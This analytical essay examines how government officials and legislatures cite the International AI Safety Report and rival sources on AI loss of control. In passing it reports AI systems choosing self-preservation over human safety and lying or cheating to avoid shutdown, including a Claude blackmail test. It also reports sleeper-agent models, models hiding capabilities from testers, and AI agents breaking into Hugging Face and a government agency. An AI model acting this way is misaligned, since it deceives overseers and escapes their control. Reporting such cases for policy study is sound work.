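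Thirteen people spoke in the debate on 8 January 2026, and none of them named the Report (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At least one had read the briefing, since Viscount Camrose, Britain's AI minister at the time of the Bletchley summit, thanked the Library for its "very helpful notes" and their definition of artificial general intelligence. Five speakers, including Lord Leong for the government, mentioned the MI5 warning. Three used the 2023 extinction statement, and one of them thought it was recent. Several quoted people at Anthropic. Fairfax, for example, said its chief executive put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

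The question itself explains some of this, since it mentioned MI5 but not the Report. Speakers also had help from ControlAI, whose staff like to begin with the extinction statement. Fairfax thanked the group for its support in preparing his speech, and Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings. But each peer had only a few minutes, and a speaker with so little time will probably cite the head of MI5 rather than a report that needs a sentence of introduction.

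Lord Clement-Jones did mention Bengio, saying he had reported experiments in which AI systems chose their own preservation over human safety. A month earlier, on 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had also quoted Bengio when opening a House of Commons debate on AI safety. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), Mohamed quoted him as saying that if people build AI systems that are smarter than us, not aligned with us and in competition with us, "we're basically cooked". No sentence in the Report is as easy to remember. Politicians can quote the Report's Chair instead of the Report, and he does not need other people's agreement on what he says in interviews.

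Mohamed also said that the idea of developers losing control of AI "is not science fiction" but the concern of the scientists who build it. Leong told the Lords that the MI5 warning was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". With McCallum's remark about Hollywood, three speakers in three months had answered the charge of fantasy before anyone made it. Mohamed cited famous names in his defence, Leong cited MI5, and McCallum offered a disclaimer. Their remarks suggest that people in quite different jobs still expected ridicule, a part of the first premise that had little evidence from officials. They can't show that raising loss of control would have harmed the speakers.

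Doubters could also have cited the Report. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party said in the debate that a growing number of experts thought the approach behind today's chatbots would never produce human-level intelligence. She gave no source, though the Report includes the view of experts who find loss of control implausible.

Leong described a problem close to the Report's evidence dilemma without naming it. He said that without a shared scientific understanding of AI systems, "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". When peers pressed him for legislation, he answered that a single AI bill covering everything would be difficult and that the government needed evidence from academics and others to decide what regulation was required. The Report's description of the dilemma would have supported this answer, but none of the officials in these examples cited the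 Report by name as a reason to delay.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's Department of Industry has a web page about each of the full editions, and both pages present the Report as a source on risks other than loss of control. For the 2025 edition, which Bengio chaired, officials listed scams, help with hacking, unreliable answers, privacy problems and wider social effects. For the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, they listed cyberattacks, misleading information and risks to jobs.

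The second list follows the Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, but the department's example of a malfunction is the less frightening one that AI can provide misleading information. An Australian official who wants to raise loss of control will therefore have to refer her colleagues to the Report itself rather than to their government's summary. She should also check the publication date, because the page gives 3 February 2025 for the 2026 edition.

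The choice was understandable because the department was writing for the general public, and people are more likely to meet a chatbot that misleads them than an agent that escapes. The department last updated both pages on 1 June 2026, the same month that an AI agent from OpenAI broke into an Australian government agency, so it may well choose a different example next time.

In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that concerns about "frontier models slipping out of control" were real but not new, and that AI development was now moving very fast. He was describing plans for an international body that would evaluate AI models before their release. The Canadian Press story reporting his remarks, published in Narcity as *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, doesn't mention the Report, even though the Report's Chair works in Montreal and Canada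 had nominated its chief science adviser to the Panel.

When Solomon called the issue of loss of control "not new," he could have cited the three editions of the Report that discussed it. But he had a more persuasive example in the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier, which he had discussed with other governments and with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Reporters were already asking him about loss of control, so he had little need for the protection of a citation. That protection is most useful to officials who raise the risk before an incident.

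### Singapore and Brussels

In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted a conference of AI safety researchers from several countries, including the United States and China. The following month it published the document they produced, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which builds on the Report. The Consensus groups research priorities under three headings: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening in systems already in use. The third covers much of the work that someone worried about loss of control would want to fund.

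They said the Consensus built on the January 2025 edition, which they described as backed by 33 governments. The Panel had 33 places at the time, including those of the three international bodies, so they were describing nominations to the Panel as government backing.

Officials can raise loss of control much more easily as a research topic than as a forecast. A Singaporean official can cite the Consensus when she asks for money to study how to shut down a misbehaving agent, without having to say how likely the misbehaviour is. She can't cite it as her government's opinion of the danger, because scientists wrote it. Singapore would probably have held the conference that produced the Consensus even without the Report, since it had already hosted one on AI in 2023. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song were among the organisers, so the Consensus is less independent of the Report than it looks.

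The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives AI companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

Independent experts drafted the Code. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and one of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of the Report's January 2025 edition. The Report may therefore have influenced the Code through them, whether or not the Code cites it. This hardly matters to an EU official. If a company asks why it must assess loss of control, she can point to the Code, which is a much better answer than a scientific report that makes no recommendations.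 She needs the Report only if someone asks why the Code includes the risk, and a critic may then notice that Bengio and Privitera worked on both.

The EU's lawmakers had also drawn on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments did sign, in November 2023, before the first edition of the Report appeared. The preamble to the AI Act repeats the Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase is vague, but an official from any country that signed the Declaration can quote it as her government's position.

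Chinese officials can also cite the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, which lists loss of control among the risks to guard against. A Chinese official who needs to justify raising the risk at home would presumably cite the Framework before a report commissioned by the UK government.

### Which kind of citation is commonest

The table sorts the nine citations from these examples into the three kinds. It leaves out the Singapore Consensus and the EU Code, because experts drafted both.

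| Date | Who and where | What they used the Report for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Kyle, letter to Onwurah | Managing AI's risks in general | Bare mention |
| 29 January 2025 | DSIT, press release | Announcing the edition before the Paris summit | Bare mention |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle, Munich speech | Risks from the models themselves | Loss of control |
| 24 February 2025 | Kyle, written statement to Parliament | The same | Loss of control |
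| January 2026 debate | House of Lords Library, briefing | How control might be lost, and why current systems can't cause it | Loss of control |
| 3 February 2026 | Narayan, launch release | Trust in AI | Bare mention |
| 3 February 2026 | Tarassenko, House of Lords | Speed of AI progress | Other risk, loosely |
| Updated 1 June 2026 | Australia's industry department, 2025 edition page | Scams, hacking, privacy | Other risk |
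| Updated 1 June 2026 | Australia's industry department, 2026 edition page | Cyberattacks, misleading information, jobs | Other risk |

Each kind of citation appears three times in the table. If the ministers' forewords to the two full editions also count, bare mentions are the most common. A wider search would probably find more of them, since every launch and summit gives ministers a reason to welcome the Report. The three citations on loss of control are weaker than they first appear, because two are the same sentence from the same minister and the third comes from library staff explaining someone else's question.

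People outside government have also cited the Report, sometimes to criticise a government. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers had announced no plans to deal with the range of current AI risks "set out in their own International AI Safety Report". This citation, too, was for risks other than loss of control. The words "their own" show that some people in Britain see the Report as the government's document. When a ministry praises the Report at its launch, critics can later use it to ask what the ministry is doing about the risks it lists.

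### Ministers who cite the AI Security Institute

British officials who want to raise loss of control have had an alternative to the Report since December 2025, when the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Three weeks after the debate on the MI5 warning, Lord Hunt quoted a December report by the Institute to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to the Institute, unintended behaviour by AI models could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". That phrase is stronger than most in the Report, and it comes from a government body, which Hunt called "our own" institute. He had just quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

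Ministers' written answers to Parliament use similar language. When asked in December 2025 about AI systems that might evade human control, Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems could pose "novel risks that emerge from models behaving in unintended ways". This is nearly the Institute's wording. He added that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously. In February 2026, less than three weeks after the new edition came out, DSIT was asked how it defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began with the same two points and then turned to the Institute's research.

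The question about a definition was the best opportunity anyone in Parliament had given a minister to cite the Report. The Report, which DSIT commissioned, had just published a definition, and Narayan had written one of its forewords. Yet his answer opened with "many experts". This may simply be because officials who draft such answers tend to reuse wording that ministers have already approved. If so, ministers would not regularly use the Report's wording until it was in the department's standard answers.

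By November 2026 the Institute had become the prime minister's source. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of parliamentary committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read from a letter by the Institute's two directors, which the Institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

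Burnham used the letter much as an official might have used the Report. He attributed the frightening claim to experts, kept their statement of uncertainty and told MPs that he didn't want to be alarmist. He then went further and himself called the situation a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the principles he wanted the G20 countries to adopt. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. The release credits the Institute and the heads of AI companies for his understanding of the risk, and doesn't mention the Report.

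The letter had some clear advantages over the Report. Burnham was worried about AI systems building their successors with little or no human involvement, and the directors wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. The evidence in the Report's 2026 edition was a year old by then. The Institute tests companies' models itself, and its directors could write to the prime minister within days. They could also answer his question directly, whereas the Report's writers have to answer the questions of 29 countries at once.

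But the letter is much less useful outside Britain. Officials wrote it to the head of their own government, so a Brazilian or Indian official who cited it would be quoting another state's advice to itself. Burnham has offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, but an offer of British help won't reassure a colleague who already thinks the subject is a British preoccupation. Australia, Canada, India, Japan and several other nominating states have set up AI safety institutes too. Officials in countries without one have fewer alternatives, so they may have more use for the Report than British ministers do. Their citations are also the least likely to turn up in an English-language search.

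The Institute's letter also does not give Britain a source fully separate from the Report, because the Institute houses most of the Report's Secretariat. If both turned out to be wrong about loss of control, a critic could blame some of the same people. An official who compares the two should at least tell her colleagues about the connection.

Narayan stopped relying on unnamed experts that week. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, a Press Association story by Lynch, reports that Times Radio asked him whether he agreed with an expert who said the possibility of extinction kept her up at night. A minister can't answer that question with a citation, and Narayan replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it." He added that he was also worried about Britain depending on technology built elsewhere. LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* reports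 that, at an earlier press conference, he had cited the break-in at the Australian agency to support his case for machines that leave people in charge. Twelve months before the radio interview, his written answer had attributed the concern to "many experts".

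## How the Report is used in the United States after Washington withheld support

Thirty countries were represented on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel in January 2025, and only the United States is missing from the 2026 list. American officials are therefore the best available test of whether the Report protects people whose own government has withheld support for it. The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. Members of Congress have repeatedly raised loss of control, but have relied on AI companies and their employees. The clearest American citation of the Report is in a California document published more than seven months before Washington withheld its support.

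### What Washington declined to do

The Commerce Department held the American seat from the start. Saif Khan of the department was on the Panel for the interim edition that Bengio chaired in 2024 and for the January 2025 edition. Bengio published the January edition nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, but the writers had finished it in early December, so the new administration had no say in it. By July 2025 the British government listed a different American on the Panel, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at Commerce. Trump's officials apparently kept the seat for their first five months and put someone new in it. Planning for the next edition ran from February to July 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the United States still had a nominee when planning ended.

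When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio told a reporter that the American government had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one. He added that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Commerce Department did not reply to a request for comment, and no official is known to have explained the decision not to sign.

The word "sign" is puzzling, because the published procedure has no step in which governments sign anything. Perhaps the Secretariat asked each government whether it still wanted to be listed as a nominating state, and Washington said no. If so, Washington removed its name from a document that would not have committed it to any of the contents.

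An American official who cites the 2026 edition should expect a colleague to say that the US government rejected it. The official can accurately reply that the United States is not among the nominating countries and has not publicly disputed any finding. A British or Kenyan official could give a stronger reply, but this one avoids conceding that the US government read the section on loss of control and found it wrong.

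The administration may have withheld support because it objected to the Report's contents, or because it was leaving international projects of every kind. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. But in February, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it joined some 90 countries and international organisations in endorsing the Delhi Declaration, the closing text of the New Delhi summit, although it had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. The Declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary. The Report isn't binding either, so the administration may have objected more to its subject than to its international character. That inference rests on only two documents, though, and the decision may have been one official's.

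### The policy around the refusal

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (German Marshall Fund, *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*). He also warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Gizmodo, *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*).

The change soon affected people who work with the government. A month after the speech, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That month the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report for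 Congress, described federal attention as shifting from safety towards security. The word "safety" in the International AI Safety Report's title had become a small liability in the Commerce Department, which had nominated the American Panel member.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported international cooperation among like-minded nations but complained that too many such efforts had advocated "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or that Chinese companies had influenced them. The first two complaints don't apply to the Report, which recommends no policy. The third concerns companies trying to shape standards for surveillance, but a hostile colleague could apply it to the Report because China nominates a Panel member and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing advise the Chair.

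Two weeks after the Report's second full edition came out, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, went further and told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists an under secretary of commerce in his delegation, so the department that had given up its Panel seat sent a senior official to the summit where Bengio presented the Report. Kratsios didn't mention the Report, but he criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name for an "atmosphere of fear".

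An American official who wants to raise loss of control has to answer the charge that the risk is "speculative." Bengio and colleagues concede much of what that word implies, but they disagree with Kratsios about what follows from weak evidence. He thinks policy should concentrate on opportunities, while they think managing the risk could take a lot of preparation and leave the decision to governments. A supporter of Kratsios could quote the Report's pages on evidence gaps as easily as the official could quote its sentence on extinction.

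Other officials have been less absolute. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, he also described a conversation about working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided how far to go. His list did not include loss of control. A month later, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real incident rather than a speculative one. State Department officials can now raise unauthorised actions by AI agents as a cybersecurity problem, a category Helberg had already accepted, without using the words "loss of control".

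The United States has also distanced itself only partly from international bodies. In February 2026 it objected to the UN Panel's mandate and asked for a recorded vote on its members, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes. In July it still sent a White House adviser to the UN's dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September it agreed to talks on AI with China, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) discuss in *AISN #82*. Agreeing to those talks suggests that it accepts that some of the dangers cross borders, but would rather discuss them with one rival than receive an assessment from 29 states.

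### What American officials cite on loss of control

In 2025 a House committee held a hearing on competition with China, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Several members turned the discussion to whether people could lose control of AI. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of the hearing in which Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about two Anthropic studies. In one, the company's Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. The other showed that "sleeper agent" models could behave normally for months before changing. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, answered that safety testing might reduce the risk, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer."

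Dunn had good reasons to choose Anthropic's work over the Report. Clark was there to answer questions about his own company's experiments, whereas quoting the Report would have meant asking him to comment on other people's work. The blackmail test was also newer than the Report's January 2025 edition. The finding came from an American company with a commercial interest in its product's reputation, which makes it harder to dismiss as foreign or as the work of campaigners. Members of Congress will often find a company more useful than a report because a committee can call the company as a witness.

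The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two U.S. senators introduced in September 2025, has its own definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. This is much broader than the Report's definition, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably meet it. A congressional aide who cites both the bill and the Report in a memo should say which definition she means, or critics will say she has exaggerated one by quoting the other.

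No federal agency is known to have cited the Report on loss of control, either before or after February 2026, though an agency could have used it in unpublished papers. Public documents from autumn 2026 suggest that agencies were thinking about other dangers. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups Trump said the force would consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, providers of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list doesn't include scientists, though a public interest group might send some.

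The Justice Department set up its own task force that month and announced it in November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as preventing misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force is also to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The Report has sections on most of these subjects, so a prosecutor could cite it on criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks with little objection from her superiors. If she wanted to add a paragraph on loss of control, in which AI systems misbehave without anyone telling them to, she would first have to explain why that risk was the department's concern.

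The states have been more receptive. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and asked three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help find a better approach. Their working group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. It adopted the three categories of risk in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and likewise classified loss of control as a malfunction. The working group also wrote that the evidence for concerns about loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft. Like Bengio, its members took no position on particular legislation.

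This counts as a loss-of-control citation, though a modest one. The California working group used the International AI Safety Report to describe loss of control and place it among other risks, not to argue that the danger is near. That is roughly what a civil servant needs for a risk register. But the citation is less independent than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both documents. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California document, was also in the writing group for the January 2025 edition of the Report. Percy Liang and Dawn Song, who contributed to the California document, were among Bengio's senior advisers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three academics who led the working group, later gave informal comments on the 2026 edition. The group may have cited the Report because its members knew it well, so their choice doesn't show that an official without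 those connections would pick it.

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its opening findings credit the working group with recommending sound principles for policy, but don't name the International AI Safety Report. The Report therefore influenced the statute only indirectly, through a state document that cites it. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. An official in Sacramento who is asked why she is raising the subject can answer that the law requires it. That answer protects her much better than citing a scientific report would, and she could still give it after Washington refused to support the Report five months after the signing.

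It is unclear whether the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois relied on the Report. The texts of the laws wouldn't settle this, because legislators usually give their sources in sponsors' memos, committee papers and floor speeches. A citation in those records would show little about the effect of Washington's refusal to support the Report unless it dated from after February 2026.

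The states' freedom has limits too. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that he wanted a federal AI standard instead of a patchwork of state ones or international standards that the United States had not set, according to the American Institute of Physics. He also defended the administration's efforts to block state legislation. These efforts threaten state laws more than the people who write them, since a governor's staff don't work for the president. But a state official who cites the Report to support a bill can expect federal opponents to use the citation as evidence that the bill imports foreign rules.

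### What happened to climate assessors in 2025

The United States has a longer record with climate assessments, and in 2025 a mandate did little to protect the federal staff who produce them. In February the administration kept American delegates away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, did not attend. NASA also cancelled the contract for the group's support staff. In March it closed Calvin's office, and she lost her job. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC.

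The National Climate Assessment is an American document, so the administration could not object to it as global governance. A 1990 law requires the government to produce one every four years. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 people working on the sixth edition, telling them it was re-evaluating the report's scope. That summer the government website that held the earlier editions went offline.

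These cases fall far short of showing that citing the AI Report would end an official's career. The administration ended people's work on assessments, but nobody is known to have lost a job for citing one. Many of the 400 contributors were academics who lost an unpaid task and kept their salaries. NASA closed Calvin's office as part of wider staff cuts, so even her dismissal isn't clear evidence of punishment for her IPCC work. Nothing public suggests that Warren suffered for serving on the AI Panel, and her country's absence from the 2026 list is enough to explain hers.

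The cases show that a legal mandate doesn't oblige an administration to value the result. Congress required the National Climate Assessment by law, while the Report's only American mandate is a request that an earlier administration joined at the Bletchley summit. If the Chair invited a federal scientist to review the next edition, she would have some reason to ask her manager first, as would a manager who remembered 2025 to refuse.

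However, the Report is much less vulnerable than either climate assessment to what the administration does next. No American agency hosts it, so none can take it offline. The Chair appoints the writers without asking governments, so Washington's withdrawal did not remove the Americans. Eight of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition work at American universities or at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Several leading American AI companies and RAND reviewed it. An American official can fairly describe it as a document that many of her country's leading researchers and companies helped to produce or check, even though her government does not back it. For the IPCC, by contrast, American climate scientists had to make their own arrangements, and a group of universities began nominating authors in place of the State Department.

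Politicians have also used an assessment that the president rejected. The government published the fourth National Climate Assessment in November 2018, during Trump's first term, and when reporters asked him about its forecast of severe economic damage he said, "I don't believe it." Three months later Democrats in Congress introduced the resolution for a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment to cut emissions. Its opening lines cited that assessment and the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming as the basis for its claims. The resolution didn't pass, but citing a document the president had dismissed did its sponsors no visible political harm, since within their party his disbelief was closer to a point in the document's favour.

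### Who can still cite the Report

Members of Congress can cite the Report freely, since the president doesn't employ them. A Democrat won't lose support among her own voters if a Republican points out that the administration withheld its support. A Republican has to consider that Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" in September 2026. If he wants to raise loss of control, citing an American company's experiment or a letter signed by American employees is less likely than citing the Report to start an argument about the UN or the British government. Dunn's questions to Clark are a good model. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so the party will tolerate more than questions.

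State officials can also cite the Report, though those in California have a statute and a governor's working group to cite too. An official in a state without a frontier AI law may get more from the Report because she has no local document to cite. Her legislature is likely to include people who follow the administration's view, so she might introduce the Report by naming the Americans who worked on it and list the nominating countries in a footnote. Retired officials can say what they like, so they least need the protection of citing the Report, and their citations would be poor evidence that this protection works.

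Current federal officials are in the hardest position, and the political appointees among them probably can't cite the Report on loss of control at all. An under secretary who did would be backing a claim the president had ridiculed with a document her government had declined to support. She would do better to cite the administration's own AI Action Plan, which has a section on making AI systems easier to understand and control. The plan says that researchers don't understand the inner workings of advanced systems well, and it proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It doesn't warn that people might lose control of AI, but it gives an appointee a reason to ask for money to prevent that.

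A career official who drafts technical papers has more freedom to use the Report. She could cite the 2025 edition and point out that a Commerce Department nominee sat on its Panel. But its evidence ends in December 2024, and a colleague may answer that the previous administration chose the nominee. She could also find the experiments she needs in the 2026 edition's reference list and cite them directly. Most of the experiments that would interest a sceptical manager involve American models, and the researchers' names would give her some protection, since the readers in Doberstein's studies trusted academics. But she would have to weigh the experiments against one another herself, when she would have wanted the Report because a neutral group had already done so.

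Federal drafters also have to check their terminology. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, which relays reporting by Military.com, an executive order told the executive branch to adopt the term. The Marine Corps then instructed its personnel to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and the rules on security and responsible use have not changed.

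The new usage is awkward for anyone writing about loss of control, because most people who warn about it use "superintelligence" in the much narrower sense of the 2025 open letter. A reader who followed the federal guidance literally would take a memo quoting that letter's call for a ban as a proposal to ban the department's own software. The Report causes less confusion because its section on loss of control doesn't depend on the word. A marine who cited it would presumably keep the published title and would only have to explain to her commander why it includes "AI Safety".

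## The UN scientific panel as a second source

Officials can now cite a second scientific assessment on loss of control, the preliminary report that the UN Panel published in July 2026. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members that February, so a colleague who dismisses the International AI Safety Report as a British document will find it harder to say the same of the Panel. More governments had a hand in setting up the Panel, but its passages on loss of control are much shorter than the Report's and have weaker references. Yoshua Bengio also helps to lead both, so the two sources are not fully independent.

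### How the General Assembly chose the members

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. Under that resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They also elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

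The UN held an open call for members and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 names, giving "due consideration" to states' nominees, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The 40 come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, which were not at the Bletchley summit and so could not name an adviser to the Report.

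On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted for the list of panel members. The United States, which objected to the whole project, and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN member states cast no vote. According to UNRIC, Ukraine had serious reservations about the expert Russia nominated, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel despite their government's vote, since members don't represent their governments.

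An official in one of the 117 states can say, "Our government voted to appoint these scientists." This is stronger than saying that her government nominated an expert who advised the Report, because a vote in the Assembly is a public act of the state. But her government voted almost five months before the scientists published anything, so it did not endorse their findings.

### Who decides the text

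No government approves what the UN Panel publishes. The UN says in its FAQ that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims full discretion over the content and says the text does not represent the views of the UN or any government. An official who writes "the UN says we could lose control of AI" therefore makes the same kind of mistake as one who writes that 30 countries back the Report. She could accurately write "a panel appointed by the UN General Assembly" instead.

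Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that these countries wanted governments to have some say in the UN Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. By his account, the negotiators could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague resolution. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC all the member governments decide them together.

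Bengio defended the separation from governments at the launch on 1 July. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the UN Panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa argued that avoiding recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The United Nations University (2025) had earlier recommended that such scientific bodies stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while making their work directly applicable to decisions. Three of its staff later helped edit and draft the preliminary report.

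The panel's lack of settled rules is a weakness that an official citing it may have to explain. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative asked them to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the members had not explained how they decide what to print when they disagree. The members name their donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. They have to declare conflicts of interest, but the preliminary report contains no individual declarations. This matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

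Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that donors or companies have captured the UN Panel. They are also hard to dismiss as opponents of the panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

The UN Panel also had little time for outside review. Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half, and they describe it as a foundation for consulting outside experts later. The Report names its reviewers, so an official citing it has a much better answer if a colleague asks who checked the work.

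### What the preliminary report contains on loss of control

The 58-page preliminary report covers health, farming, jobs, languages, children's rights and much else. Only one short paragraph has the heading "Loss of control". In it, the UN Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. The panel considered current oversight inadequate because testers cannot reliably tell when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. The paragraph has no references. The executive summary and later sections also mention loss of control in scattered sentences.

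The table compares these passages with the Report's 2026 edition.

| | The Report, February 2026 | The UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | None |
| Current systems | They lack the capabilities to cause it | No judgment on capabilities, but oversight of agents is inadequate |
| Direction | Improving in relevant areas | Risk growing as agents gain freedom to act |
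| Likelihood | "Unusually ambiguous" | No estimate |
| Experts who doubt the risk | Included | Not mentioned |
| Worst outcome | Extinction, in some experts' view | "Catastrophic outcomes", from misuse as well as from failures of control |

The UN Panel's wording is therefore stronger about the present and milder about the worst case. The most useful sentence for an official is in its executive summary: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The members add that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. A manager who reads only the first few pages of the Panel's preliminary report learns that nobody knows how to reliably prevent loss of control, whereas the summary of the International AI Safety Report would reassure him about current systems. A sceptic can reply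 that the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure likely, and the Panel's text doesn't settle that argument.

An official who cites the panel may be embarrassed if a colleague checks its references. For the claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, the members cite a 2015 paper on designing AI systems that accept correction. Two of its four authors later wrote the book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. For the claim that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, the members cite a 2024 survey co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. Both works may be sound, but the survey came out before the experiments on OpenAI's o1 and o3 models that the Report describes, so an official would do better to take her evidence from the Report.

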